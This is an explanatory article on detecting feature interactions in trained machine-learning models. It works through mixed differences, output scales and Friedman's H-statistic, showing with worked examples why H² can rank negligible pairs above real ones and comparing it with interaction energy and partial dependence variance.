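# Detecting which input features interact in trained models

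## What it means for two inputs to interact in a model

A trained model is a function that takes the values of some input features, such as a house's district and number of bedrooms, and returns a prediction, such as its price. Two features interact in the model when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. For example, district and number of bedrooms interact if an extra bedroom adds more to the predicted price in the centre of town than at the edge.

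Interactions limit how well anyone can understand a model one feature at a time. Without them, one curve per feature would describe the whole model, and the curves would add up to every prediction. Neural networks and ensembles of decision trees learn interactions that nobody specified beforehand, which is a large part of their appeal. The user then has to find out which interactions the model learned, and a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs to check. Interaction detectors are procedures for doing this search. Some need only the model's predictions, while others use its weights or the structure of its trees.

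The idea of interaction comes from agricultural statistics. Fisher and Mackenzie (1923), in *Studies in crop variation. II. The manurial response of different potato varieties*, examined a common assumption of the time, that varieties of a crop respond differently to different manures. If they do, the effect of the manure depends on the variety, and the two interact. The analysis of variance (ANOVA), which Ronald Fisher developed in those years, divides the variation in yields into a part for variety, a part for manure and a part for their combination. Bailey (2017), in *Inference from Randomized (Factorial) Experiments*, credits Fisher with developing the notion of interaction for experiments of this kind. In 2004 the statistician Giles Hooker applied the idea to machine learning in *Discovering Additive Structure in Black Box Functions*. Hooker asked how close a learned function comes to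 a sum of simpler ones, and scored a group of features by how much of the function is lost when a sum without their interaction replaces it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, still use ANOVA-style tables of main effects and pairwise interactions, which they compute by querying a neural network over a grid of inputs.

### Additive functions and the mixed difference

According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* (Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues, 2008), x1 and x2 do not interact in a function f if f equals the sum of two functions, one that does not depend on x1 and one that does not depend on x2. Both functions may depend on any of the other features. In the paper's example, sin(x1 + x2) + x1·x3, x1 interacts with both x2 and x3, but x2 and x3 do not interact, because the first term leaves out x3 and the second leaves out x2.

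The two simplest cases are a sum and a product:

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1·x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Raising x2 from 1 to 3 adds 2 to the sum x1 + x2 whatever x1 is. It adds 2 to the product x1 × x2 when x1 is 1, and 4 when x1 is 2.

This comparison works for any function. Pick two values of each feature, a and a′ for x1 and b and b′ for x2, and hold all the other features fixed. Those fixed values are the context. Moving x1 from a to a′ changes the output by f(a′, b) − f(a, b) while x2 sits at b, and by f(a′, b′) − f(a, b′) while x2 sits at b′. Subtract the first change from the second and the result is the mixed difference:

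f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b)

The interaction is the output with both inputs changed, minus the output with only the first changed, minus the output with only the second changed, plus the output with neither changed. This gives 5 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 0 for the sum in the table and 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2 for the product.

If the features do not interact, the mixed difference is zero for every choice of values and every context, since each part of the sum cancels. The converse holds too. Suppose the mixed difference is always zero, and keep a and b as fixed reference values. Rearranging gives

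f(x1, x2) = f(x1, b) + [f(a, x2) − f(a, b)]

where the first piece does not involve x2 and the bracket does not involve x1. That is the required sum, so the two definitions agree. For smooth functions the mixed partial derivative does the same job; it is the limit of the mixed difference, divided by the sizes of the two steps, as the steps shrink.

The mixed difference has the same units as the output, which makes it easy to interpret. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* uses a model that prices a small house in a bad location at 150,000, a small house in a good location at 200,000 and a big house in a bad location at 250,000. If the model prices a big house in a good location at 300,000, the mixed difference is zero. If it prices that house at 400,000, size and location interact, and the mixed difference is 100,000.

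However, a mixed difference of zero at one set of values doesn't prove that two features don't interact. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) gives the example of ReLU(x1 + x2), where ReLU is a common neural-network operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When both features are tested at 1 and 2, the mixed difference is 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0. When they are tested at −1 and 1, it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. The values of other features can also hide an interaction. In x1·x2·x3, for example, the mixed difference for x1 and x2 is always 0 when x3 is 0.

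Interaction is also different from correlation, although Sorokina and colleagues note that some writers use the same word for both. Correlation describes how two features occur together in the data, while interaction describes how the function combines them. For example, two features interact in a product even if they are independent, but a sum has no interaction however closely its features are correlated.

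### Main effects, and why the split is not unique

A main effect is the part of the output that depends on one feature alone, and it can be nonlinear. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) shows an additive table in which moving x1 from 1 to 2 lowers the output by 10 and moving it from 2 to 3 lowers it by another 20, while x2 adds 20 at every value of x1.

Once an interaction is present, though, how much we attribute to the main effects is partly a matter of convention. For example, x1 + x2 + x1·x2 has two main-effect terms and an interaction term, but it can also be written as (x1 + 1)·(x2 + 1) − 1, which has no separate main-effect terms. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, make the same point with two yes/no features. They write down four models that make identical predictions, each with an intercept, two main effects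 and an interaction table. The tables look like different logical operations (AND, OR, "exactly one of the two"), so a reader would probably interpret each model differently.

The mixed difference depends only on the predictions, so this rewriting doesn't change it. It is −1 in each of the four models. Whether two features interact therefore has a definite answer, even when the predictions can be split into main effects and interaction in more than one way.

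Lengerich and colleagues divide a model's output between main effects and interactions using the functional ANOVA, the version of Fisher's decomposition that applies to functions. It gives the interaction only the variation that main effects cannot explain, so every row and column of the interaction table must average to zero. These averages are weighted by how often each value occurs. For example, suppose the model is x1·x2, with independent features that are each 0 or 1. If both are 1 half the time, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance of the output. If x2 is instead 1 in nine rows out of ten, the interaction's share drops to about 9%, because the product is then nearly the same as x1. The function is the same in both cases, with a mixed difference of 1, so the share of variance a detector reports depends on the dataset as well as the model.

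### Groups of three or more

The definition extends to larger groups. A group of k features has a k-way interaction if f cannot be written as a sum of k functions, each of which leaves out at least one feature in the group. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) gives the example x1·x2 + sin(x2 + x3 + x4), which has a two-way interaction between x1 and x2 and a three-way interaction among x2, x3 and x4.

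Each pair of three features can interact without the three forming a three-way interaction. A three-way interaction is present when the mixed difference of two features varies with the third. In x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x1·x3, changing x1 and x2 from 0 to 1 gives a mixed difference of 1 whatever the value of x3, so there is no three-way interaction. In x1·x2·x3, the same calculation gives x3, so there is one.

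If a group of inputs interacts, so does every smaller group of two or more inside it. To see why, suppose x1 and x2 do not interact. Then f is the sum of one function that doesn't depend on x1 and one that doesn't depend on x2. Each function leaves out a member of {x1, x2, x3}, so there is no three-way interaction among them. The same argument rules out an interaction in any larger group that contains a non-interacting pair.

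Sorokina and colleagues credit this property to Hooker's 2004 paper and use it to narrow the search. A hundred features form 161,700 triples, but only triples whose three pairs all interact need testing. The guarantee holds for exact interactions, but a detector relies on estimated scores and a cutoff. If it wrongly drops a weak pair, it also drops every triple containing that pair.

### Partial dependence

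Checking the mixed difference in every context is seldom practical, so many detectors average over contexts instead. Their usual tool is partial dependence: the average prediction when one or more features take chosen values and the other features keep the values they have in the data. For one feature and a dataset of n rows,

PD1(a) = (1/n) · [f(a, z(1)) + f(a, z(2)) + … + f(a, z(n))]

where z(i) stands for the values of all the other features in row i. Here is the calculation for the model x1·x2 and a dataset of three rows:

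| Row | x1 | x2 | Prediction | With x1 set to 1 | With x1 set to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Average | | | | 2 | 6 |

So PD1(1) = 2 and PD1(3) = 6. Changing x1 from 1 to 3 raises the prediction by 4 on average, but by 0, 2 and 10 in the individual rows. This variation between rows is the interaction, and it isn't visible in the average. Setting x1 to 3 in row A also evaluates the model at (3, 0), an input that is not in the dataset. When features are strongly correlated, many such inputs are unrealistic, and they are one source of false interactions.

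The partial dependence of a model on two features, x1 and x2, is its average output over the other features when x1 and x2 are held fixed. If the two do not interact, the model is the sum of a function that does not use x2 and a function that does not use x1. Averaging over the other features then leaves a function of x1 alone plus a function of x2 alone. Friedman's H-statistic measures how far a model's partial dependence departs from such a sum.

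However, two features can interact even when their partial dependence surface is additive. Let three features take the values −1 and 1, with x3 taking each value equally often, and let the model be x1·x2·x3. Changing x1 and x2 from −1 to 1 gives a mixed difference of 4 when x3 is 1 and −4 when x3 is −1. The average is zero, and the partial dependence surface for x1 and x2 is flat. Gao and Sun define the interaction of a pair on this surface, so x1 and x2 do not interact by their definition, although they do by the stricter one. Exact cancellation is presumably rare in real models, but partial cancellation need not be, and it makes an interaction look weaker than it is.

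### The scale of the output

Whether two features interact also depends on the units of the output. Classifiers are the common case, since many of them compute log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert the result to a probability p. Take two features that are each 0 or 1 and the model with log-odds −3 + 2x1 + 2x2. Next to it, put the same model with an intercept of −2:

| x1 | x2 | Log-odds, intercept −3 | Probability | Log-odds, intercept −2 | Probability |
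| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Mixed difference | | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

Both models are additive in log-odds. In the model with intercept −3, switching on x1 raises the probability by 0.22 when x2 is off and by 0.46 when x2 is on, so the mixed difference in probability is about 0.24. This happens because the curve that converts log-odds to probability is S-shaped and steepest at a probability of one half, so equal steps in log-odds can make unequal steps in probability. With an intercept of −2, the two steps lie symmetrically around the middle of the curve and raise the probability equally, so the interaction in probability is zero.

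*Non-significant p-values?*, a guide to logistic regression, therefore slightly overstates the case in claiming that converting back to the natural scale always introduces an interaction. The exception is narrow, though, because if x1 could also take the value 2, moving it from 1 to 2 while x2 goes from 0 to 1 would give a mixed difference of −0.28 in probability.

Medical statisticians have long faced this problem. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives three measures of interaction for a trial of two treatments. One is the mixed difference in response rates, and the other two are ratios, one built from risk ratios and one from odds ratios, for which 1 means no interaction. For the model with intercept −3, the difference is +0.24, a positive interaction. The risk-ratio measure is 0.731 × 0.047 / 0.269², or about 0.48, a negative interaction. The odds-ratio measure is exactly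 1, so it shows no interaction.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that when two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. Let p11 be the probability of the outcome with both factors present, p10 and p01 the probabilities with only one present, and p00 the probability with neither. No interaction on the difference scale means p11 = p10 + p01 − p00, and none on the ratio scale means p11·p00 = p10·p01. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (p10 − p00)·(p01 − p00) = 0, so at least one of the factors has no effect on its own.

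Some interactions disappear under a suitable change of scale. For example, taking the logarithm turns the product of two positive features into a sum. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* traces the idea of removable interactions to the psychologist Loftus. Other interactions survive every rescaling that keeps the outputs in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the case of a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. No such rescaling can turn a rise into a fall, so the two effects can never become equal, which makes crossing interactions like this one the most robust kind.

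Detectors measure interactions on different output scales. Gao and Sun use log-odds or log-rates, Tsang and colleagues use a classifier's raw score before it is converted to a probability, and the chapter *Feature Interaction* allows the H-statistic to be computed on probabilities. Two detectors could therefore give different results for the same classifier and both be correct.

### What a claimed interaction is about

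"These two features interact" can be a claim about a model or about the process that produced its data. Everything so far concerns the model, and whether two features interact in a model is a mathematical fact about a function. But people often want to know about the process that produced the data. For example, Sorokina and colleagues analysed records of bird abundance and found a strong interaction between time and location, which arose because a fatal eye disease was spreading slowly through the birds from the northeastern United States.

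A model may contain interactions that are absent from the process that generated the data. Gao and Sun observe that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, because it also fits noise. A model may also be unable to express an interaction that exists. For example, an ensemble of trees that each split on a single feature always has additive output. Some methods are designed to study interactions in the data rather than in a particular model. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) measures how much interactions add to predictive power and sets aside the mechanism of any specific model. Someone auditing a deployed credit model, however, needs to understand that model's mechanism, because even an interaction learned from noise affects the applicants.

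Claims about interactions can also be global, covering a dataset or the whole range of inputs, or local, covering a single prediction. Suppose a model contains the term x1·x2·x3, all three features are 0 or 1, and x3 is 1 in one row out of a hundred. Averaged over the data, the squared mixed difference of x1 and x2 is 0.01, so a global ranking would probably put the pair near the bottom. But in the row where x3 is 1, the squared difference is 1, and an explanation of that prediction would be wrong if it left out the pair. Local methods usually compare the row with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, so their results also depend on the baseline chosen.

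Detecting an interaction is different from assigning it credit for a prediction. Tsang and colleagues show the difference with a model that scores the sentiment of text. Suppose the words "bad" and "awful" each lower the score by 2 on their own but only by 3 together, because the second adds less once the first is there. The mixed difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1. This correctly shows that the words interact, since their effects do not add up. As credit, however, +1 would be absurd, because it would imply that "bad" and "awful" together made the text more positive. For credit, Tsang and colleagues use the score with both words present minus the score at the baseline, which here is −3.

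## Friedman's H-statistic

Friedman's H-statistic is the share of the variation in two features' joint effect that their main effects don't explain. It compares a model's joint partial dependence on the two features with the sum of its partial dependence on each one, because these match when the features do not interact. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduced the statistic for models built from simple if-then rules, but it needs only predictions, so it works for any model.

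### The formulas

Each partial dependence function must be centred before the comparison by subtracting its average over the data. Otherwise even an additive model would appear to have an interaction, because every partial dependence function includes the average prediction, so the sum of two single-feature functions includes it twice and the joint function only once. For example, suppose the model is x1 + x2, with independent features that are each 0 or 1 half the time. At (1, 1) the joint partial dependence is 2, while the single-feature ones are 1.5 each and add up to 3. After centring, the joint value is 1 and the single-feature values are 0.5 each, so the sum matches.

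Write C1, C2 and C12 for the centred partial dependence on x1, on x2 and on both. The pairwise statistic is

H²(1,2) = mean of (C12 − C1 − C2)² ÷ mean of C12²

Both means are over the rows of the data, with each function evaluated at the row's values. The numerator, the interaction energy, is the average squared error from describing the joint effect of the two features as the sum of their separate effects, so it measures the absolute size of the interaction. The denominator is the total variation of the joint effect, including main effects. The ratio is 0 if the joint effect is additive and 1 if the features act only through their interaction.

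A second statistic shows whether a feature interacts with anything at all. Let F be the centred prediction and R1 the centred partial dependence on all features except x1. To get R1 for a row, keep the row's other features and average the prediction over the values of x1 in the data. The one-against-all statistic is

H²(1) = mean of (F − C1 − R1)² ÷ mean of F²

Here the numerator measures the part of the predictions that cannot be written as a function of x1 plus a function of the other features, and the denominator is the variance of the predictions. Because F is the prediction itself rather than an average over contexts, this statistic also detects three-way effects that averaging removes from every pairwise surface.

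For three features, the statistic subtracts everything that single features and pairs explain:

H²(1,2,3) = mean of (C123 − C12 − C13 − C23 + C1 + C2 + C3)² ÷ mean of C123²

The main effects are added back because each one is contained in two of the pairwise surfaces, so subtracting those surfaces removes it twice. If the three features are independent and take the values −1 and 1 equally often, the statistic is 1 for x1·x2·x3 and 0 for x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x1·x3.

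The whole-model statistic is the share of the predictions' variance that the main effects of all p features miss:

H² = mean of (F − C1 − C2 − … − Cp)² ÷ mean of F²

This last formula is not in the 2008 paper. In *Interaction Statistics*, the manual for the R package hstats, Mayer (2024) traces it to a 2023 undergraduate thesis from Warsaw by Żółkowski, Krzyziński and Fijałkowski. They call one minus this value the additivity index.

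Friedman and Popescu meant the first three statistics to be used in sequence. The one-against-all values identify the features that take part in some interaction, the pairwise values identify their partners, and the three-way values show whether a feature interacts with two partners separately or jointly. They tested this sequence on 5,000 simulated rows with 100 features, 92 of which had no effect. After subtracting the values expected without interactions, they recovered the two interactions built into the data, one among x1, x2 and x3 and one between x4 and x5, and found no evidence of others.

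### A worked example

Gao and Sun give a small model that shows both how the calculation works and how it can mislead. Four independent features take the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the model is

f = 10x1 + x1x2 + εx3x4

where ε is a small positive number. The average prediction is zero, so there is nothing to centre.

We find C12 by fixing x1 and x2 and averaging over the other two features. The product x3x4 is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its term averages to zero and C12 = 10x1 + x1x2. Fixing only x1 makes x1x2 average to zero as well, which leaves C1 = 10x1. Fixing only x2 makes every term average to zero, so C2 = 0.

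| x1 | x2 | C12 | C1 + C2 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | −9 | −10 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −11 | −10 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Every squared difference is 1, so the interaction energy is 1. The mean of C12² is (81 + 121 + 81 + 121)/4 = 101, so H²(1,2) = 1/101, or about 0.01.

For x3 and x4, the same steps give C34 = εx3x4 and C3 = C4 = 0. The numerator and denominator are both ε², so H²(3,4) = 1 for every ε above zero. If ε is 0.001, switching x3 from −1 to 1 changes the prediction by 0.002, while switching x2 changes it by 2. The pairwise statistic still gives the negligible pair the highest possible score, even though the important pair scores near zero.

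The one-against-all statistic works better here. It is 1/(101 + ε²) for x1 and x2, and ε²/(101 + ε²) for x3 and x4. All features share one denominator, so Mayer considers these values comparable across features, but considers the pairwise values hard to compare across pairs.

Ridgeway, in *Estimate the strength of interaction effects*, a manual page for the R package gbm, gives a shortcut for a linear model with a product term. If the two features are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and the coefficients are β1 and β2 for the features and β3 for the product, then

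H = |β3| / √(β1² + β2² + β3²)

With coefficients 10, 0 and 1, H is 1/√101, or about 0.1, and H² is the 1/101 above. The gbm package returns H, but hstats returns H² by default, so it helps to check which one a program prints. Ridgeway also warns that the result is 0/0 if neither feature has any effect. This happens for x2 and x3 in the example. x2 matters to the model, but its effect averages to zero, so the joint surface of x2 and x3 is flat.

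### How many predictions it takes

On real data, C12 for one row is computed by putting that row's x1 and x2 into all n rows of the dataset and averaging the n predictions. Doing this for every row takes n² predictions. C1 and C2 are computed the same way and take n² each, so one pair needs 3n². The one-against-all statistic needs 2n² + n, because F takes only one prediction per row. (*Feature Interaction* gives 2n² for the pair and 3n² for one-against-all, which seems to be the wrong way round.) A three-way statistic needs seven functions and so 7n² predictions.

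Each single-feature function can be reused across pairs, so scoring all pairs of 100 features requires 100 + 4,950 functions. Each function takes n² predictions, for a total of 505 billion with n = 10,000 rows. The hstats package reduces this by drawing a random sample of 500 rows and computing pairwise values only among the five features with the largest one-against-all values. With these defaults, 100 features take about 52 million predictions.

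Sampling makes the result unstable, though. *Interaction Statistics*, the introductory page of hstats, warns that estimates from such small subsets are typically not very robust, and *Feature Interaction* recommends repeating the calculation to see whether the values settle. Some analysts use far fewer than 500 rows, such as Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), who scored one model on 30 randomly chosen rows and another on 20 in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*. Suppose an interaction appears only when a yes/no feature is "yes", which happens in 1% of rows. A random sample of 30 rows has about a 74% chance of containing no such row, and then the estimated interaction is zero. With 500 rows that chance falls below 1%, but only about five of the rows show the interaction.

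A grid is another way to keep computation from growing as n². Gao and Sun evaluate each surface at 12 values per feature, or 144 cells, and average every cell over 3,000 rows. The computation for each pair then grows linearly with the number of rows.

Computation time is largely no longer a problem for ensembles of decision trees. In *WOODELF++*, Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026) use the structure of the trees to compute, for each row and each group of features, the partial dependence on the group minus what its smaller subgroups account for. For a pair, this is the quantity that is squared in the numerator of H², apart from the centring. Their program computed these values for groups of every size on 400,000 rows in five minutes. The direct method would need 480 billion predictions for a single pair on that dataset.

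### Why values can exceed 1

The H-statistic can exceed 1 even in exact arithmetic, although it is meant to be a share. Several descriptions, including the one by Inglis and colleagues, give its range as 0 to 1. Ridgeway calls larger values impossible and attributes them to rounding errors.

Take the model (x1 − x2)² + x1 and a dataset of three rows in which the two features are always equal:

| x1 | x2 | C12 | C1 | C2 | C12 − C1 − C2 |
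| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |

The numerator is 8/9 and the denominator is 2/3, so H² = 4/3. The squared term is zero in every actual row, so it contributes nothing to C12, but C1 and C2 average over combinations that are not in the data, such as (−1, 1), where the squared term is 4. The numerator therefore contains variation that the denominator lacks. On the full grid of nine combinations, equally weighted, the same model has an H² of 8/13, or about 0.62.

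Mayer likewise attributes values above 1 to the extrapolation that partial dependence involves. Strong correlation between the features makes such values more likely, but a small sample can produce them even when the features are independent in the population. For example, εx3x4 has an H² of 1.09 in a sample of ten rows that contains (1, 1) five times, (−1, −1) three times, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) once each.

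### When the division reverses two pairs

In the worked example, dividing by the total variation ranked the negligible pair first. Gao and Sun derive the exact condition under which this happens. They compute the statistic on a grid, weighting each cell by the product of the weights of its two feature values. The surface's value in each cell then splits, as in the functional ANOVA, into the overall mean, a row effect, a column effect and a remainder that averages to zero along every row and column.

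Now square the deviations from the overall mean and average them over the grid. The cross terms vanish. Within a row, the row effect is constant and the remainder averages to zero, so their product averages to zero too. The same holds for columns. The product of a row effect and a column effect averages to zero because, with product weights, its average is the product of two averages that are both zero. The total variation is therefore M + Δ, where M is the energy of the main effects and Δ is the interaction energy, and

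H² = Δ / (M + Δ) = 1 / (1 + M/Δ)

This also explains why H² on such a grid never exceeds 1.

The statistic depends only on the ratio M/Δ, and it falls as the ratio rises. So if pair u has more interaction energy than pair v, and both have some, H² ranks v above u exactly when

Mu/Δu > Mv/Δv

In the example, the ratios are 100 for the pair (1,2) and 0 for the pair (3,4). More generally, a pair with four times the interaction energy of another ranks below it if its main effects have more than four times the energy of the other pair's. If all pairs had equally strong main effects, no reversal could happen. In practice, important features usually have main effects as well as interactions, so the condition for a reversal is easy to meet.

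Main effects do not affect the interaction energy. Adding any function of a single feature to the model changes the row effects, the column effects or the overall mean, but not the remainder. For example, adding 10x1 to x1x2 leaves the energy at 1 but lowers H² from 1 to 1/101. Adding 100x1 instead lowers H² to 1/10,001.

A better fit doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Suppose the true function is 10x1 + x1x2 and the term εx3x4 is a fitting error that shrinks as the training data grow. The fitted models approach the true function, but H²(3,4) stays at 1 because multiplying a surface by a constant doesn't change its H². The energy of the false pair, by contrast, is ε² and goes to zero.

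Gao and Sun turn this into a guarantee for the energy, though no such guarantee exists for H². Let d be the size of the weakest true interaction and e the largest error in any estimated surface, both measured by root mean square. If e is less than d/2, every interacting pair has more estimated energy than every non-interacting pair. Removing the main effects never makes an error larger, so a pair without an interaction has an estimated size of at most e. A pair with an interaction has an estimated size of at least d − e, which is more than e.

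The energy depends on how often each value occurs in the data. For two independent yes/no features that are "yes" in shares q1 and q2 of the rows, the energy equals the squared mixed difference of their partial dependence surface times q1(1 − q1)·q2(1 − q2). This last factor is small when either feature has a rare value.

### The comparison on fitted models

To see how often reversals happen in practice, Gao and Sun trained models with XGBoost, a widely used program for building ensembles of decision trees. The training data came from twelve functions with known interactions, with 10,000 rows and 32 random seeds for each function. They ranked all feature pairs in each model by H² and by interaction energy, using the same grids for both. On average, the top 15 pairs included 48% of the true pairs when ranked by H² and 88% when ranked by energy. Average precision, which takes the whole ranking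 into account, was 0.38 for H² and 0.90 for energy. TreeSHAP, a score computed from the structure of the trees, found 87% of the true pairs, so dropping the division was enough to match a method that uses the model's internals.

Of the false pairs in the H² top 15, 88% joined two irrelevant features. For example, in one run with 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten largest energies, but H² put only five of them in its top 15. The other ten were pairs of irrelevant features with energies between 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁷, at least four orders of magnitude below the weakest true pair. They ranked high because their main effects were also tiny, which kept M/Δ between 8 and 42, while for the true pairs it went up to 112. A ratio of 8 gives an H² of 0.11, and a ratio of 112 gives 0.009.

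In about 354,000 comparisons of a true pair with a false one from the same run, the energy ranked the true pair higher 99.4% of the time. H² reversed 7.5% of these correct orderings. In a model with 435 pairs, 425 of them false, a true pair that ranks below 7.5% of the false ones has about 32 of them above it, which is enough to push it out of the top 15.

The functions in this test have many irrelevant features, which is the hardest setting for H². The ranking also covered every pair, whereas Friedman and Popescu advise looking for interactions only among features that matter to the model. Screening out the other features would presumably remove most of the 88%. It would not help with a weak interaction between two moderately important features, because the reversal condition can hold there too.

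Other researchers had run into the same problem. Inglis and colleagues fitted a random forest to 1,000 simulated rows with ten features, five of them irrelevant and only x1 and x2 interacting. H² correctly flagged x1 and x2 but also showed many strong interactions among the irrelevant features, which disappeared when they left out the division. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, fitted a boosted model to data from the same benchmark function and found two pairs of irrelevant features at the top of the H ranking.

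### Share or size

The argument for dividing is that a share is easy to read and has no units. The hstats page gives an example using a model of the logarithm of house prices in Miami. Interactions account for about 10% of the variation in predictions, and those involving distance to the ocean account for about 6%. About 8.5% of the joint effect of distance to the ocean and house age comes from their interaction. If a model predicts the price itself rather than its logarithm, switching from dollars to thousands of dollars leaves H² unchanged but makes the interaction energy a million times smaller. *Feature Interaction* and *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) both list comparability across features and models as a strength of the statistic.

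However, H² lets us compare an interaction's share across models, but not its strength. The models 10x1 + x1x2 and 3x1 + x1x2 have the same interaction, yet H² is 1/101 for the first and 1/10 for the second.

Inglis and colleagues therefore use the square root of the interaction energy, and hstats offers the same quantity as an option. It is in the units of the prediction. For a model of the logarithm of house prices, a value of 0.05 means that the interaction typically shifts the predicted price by about 5%. Two models of the same outcome are directly comparable on this scale, and Inglis and colleagues use it to compare a random forest with a nearest-neighbour model of college enrolment. (The formula in *Feature Interaction* leaves out the division by n, so its value would grow with the number of rows.)

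H² is useful for checking whether two separate curves describe the joint effect of two chosen features well. If H² is 0.01, the curves miss only 1% of that effect. Ranking pairs by energy is better for finding the interactions that move a model's predictions most. Using H² for that search seems to me a mistake unless the irrelevant features have been removed first, and even then the order can be wrong.

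Friedman and Popescu themselves suggested a compromise for people who care only about influential interactions: divide the energy of each pair by the variance of the model's predictions, as in the one-against-all statistic. With ε = 0.1, the worked example looks like this:

| Pair | Interaction energy | H² | Energy ÷ variance of predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
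| x3, x4 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.000099 |

The result has no units, and because the denominator is the same for every pair, it ranks them exactly as the energy does.

None of these versions has an accepted cutoff for a strong interaction, and none shows what the interaction looks like. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, recommends plotting the partial dependence surface of any pair with a high score. This check is also useful for the energy. Inglis and colleagues ranked pairs by the square root of the energy in a model of cervical cancer risk. A patient's number of sexually transmitted diseases and number of sexual partners got a moderate score, but the plotted surface for that pair was flat. The scores came from a random sample of 30 patients, so sampling noise may explain the discrepancy.

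## Variation in a feature's effect as a sign of interaction

Another way to find interactions is to apply the definition directly. If x1 interacts with x2, the measured effect of x1 should change with the value of x2. Some detectors measure the overall strength of a feature's effect, while others use its whole curve or its slope over a small step. They also differ in whether they average over the remaining features before or after looking for variation. Averaging first can miss interactions, because effects that cancel in an average can't be recovered from it.

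### Partial dependence variance

Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy proposed the simplest version in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*. It starts from the joint partial dependence of two features, PD12(a, b), on a grid of values:

1. Hold x2 at b and take the standard deviation of PD12(a, b) as a runs over the values of x1. This is s1(b), the strength of x1 when x2 is b.
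2. Do this for every b and take the standard deviation of the strengths.
3. Swap the two features, which gives strengths s2(a), and average the two results.

In one line, the score is

V(1,2) = ½ · [SD of s1(b) over b + SD of s2(a) over a]

For a feature with categories instead of numbers, the strength is the range of the partial dependence values divided by four.

Here is the calculation for a sum and a product, with both features taking the values 1, 2 and 3:

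| x2 held at | x1 + x2 for x1 = 1, 2, 3 | Strength | x1·x2 for x1 = 1, 2, 3 | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 3, 6, 9 | 3 |
| SD of strengths | | 0 | | 1 |

Both models are symmetric in the two features, so V is 0 for the sum and 1 for the product. V is 0 for any additive surface, because changing x2 moves the whole curve for x1 up or down without changing its spread.

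Greenwell and colleagues tested the measure on Jerome Friedman's benchmark function, 10·sin(πx1x2) + 20(x3 − 0.5)² + 10x4 + 5x5 plus noise. The ten features are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Five are irrelevant, and only x1 and x2 interact. On 500 simulated rows, they fitted a neural network with one hidden layer of eight units, which reached a cross-validated R² of 0.94. The pair (x1, x2) clearly had the highest score.

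They then fitted boosted decision trees to the same data. For this model, the H-statistic had ranked two pairs of irrelevant features, (x8, x9) and (x7, x10), highest. Partial dependence variance again ranked (x1, x2) first, probably because it involves no division. An irrelevant feature has a strength near zero at every value of its partner, so its strength cannot vary much. However, the comparison uses only one dataset and one boosted model.

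The benchmark also shows that the measure can miss a change in the shape of a feature's effect. As x1 goes from 0 to 1, the interaction term rises from 0 to 10 when x2 = 0.5, but rises to 10 and falls back to 0 when x2 = 1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 3.08, so the measure gives x1 the same strength at both values of x2. It detects the pair mainly because x1 has little effect when x2 is near 0.

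The measure can also miss an interaction completely. Let x1 and x2 each be −1 or 1 and let the model be x1·x2. Raising x1 from −1 to 1 raises the output by 2 when x2 is 1 and lowers it by 2 when x2 is −1. The standard deviation used to measure the effect's strength ignores its direction, so the strength is the same in both cases. V is therefore 0, even though the model is purely an interaction and H² = 1.

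Adding main effects makes the same interaction detectable. In 10x1 + x1·x2, the slope in x1 is 11 or 9 depending on x2, and V rises to 1. If we also add 10x2, V rises to 2. Once the main effects are large enough that no slope changes sign, increasing them further does not change V.

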